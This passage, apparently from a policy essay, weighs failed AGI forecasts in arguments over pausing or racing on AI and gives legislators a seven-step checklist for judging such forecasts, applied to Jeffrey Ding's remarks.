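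The case for racing ahead also depends on when advanced AI will arrive. Hendrix reports that in September President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". His reasoning is most plausible if a decisive advance is near. An early lead matters less if AI improves gradually for decades, so the failed forecasts that sceptics use against a pause also weaken the case for a race. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how claims of imminent AGI can also be used to argue for light regulation.

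Governments could also prepare for a pause without starting one. Leaders at several AI companies have backed a statement, reproduced by Clark, that society "may need the option to buy time". Such preparation still requires some forecast. In its own argument for keeping options open, LawAI assumes a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years. This claim is much weaker than a prediction of AGI in 2027, and no missed forecast date so far has come close to refuting it.

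### Checking a failed forecast

A legislator who is shown a failed forecast as a reason to oppose a bill can check it in seven steps:

1. **Wording.** Find the original statement, since quotations change and some are doubtful.
2. **Probability.** See what odds the forecaster gave. A miss means much more at 95% than at 20%.
3. **Deadline.** Check that the whole period has passed, including the late end of any range.
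4. **Track record.** Look for the forecaster's other predictions, both right and wrong.
5. **Rival forecasts.** Ask what other people predicted about the same event, including sceptics.
6. **Interests.** Consider what the forecaster gains from being believed, and what the critic gains from the failure.
7. **Policy.** Ask whether the bill would still be worth passing if the event came ten years later.

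Someone short of time should start with the last step, because if the bill doesn't depend on the date, the other answers will rarely change the vote.

Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread through economies, says in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* that since 2017 he has "always been surrounded by people who say that AGI is two years away". He takes this as a reason for America to focus on spreading AI through its economy instead of racing to AGI.

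Ding is recalling conversations, so his account gives no exact wording to check and no odds. He doesn't name the forecasters, so readers can't check their full records. Any two-year forecasts from 2017 to 2023 have clearly failed, but the most recent ones may not be due yet. Most researchers in the large 2016 survey expected a much longer wait, which suggests that his acquaintances were unusual. Forecasting panels, however, have recently underestimated AI's progress. Ding's conclusion favours his own field of research, though he admits that forecasting technology is very difficult. His memories are a fair reason to distrust a confident two-year forecast and give some support to his doubts about a race, but they have almost no bearing on a law that requires companies to report incidents.
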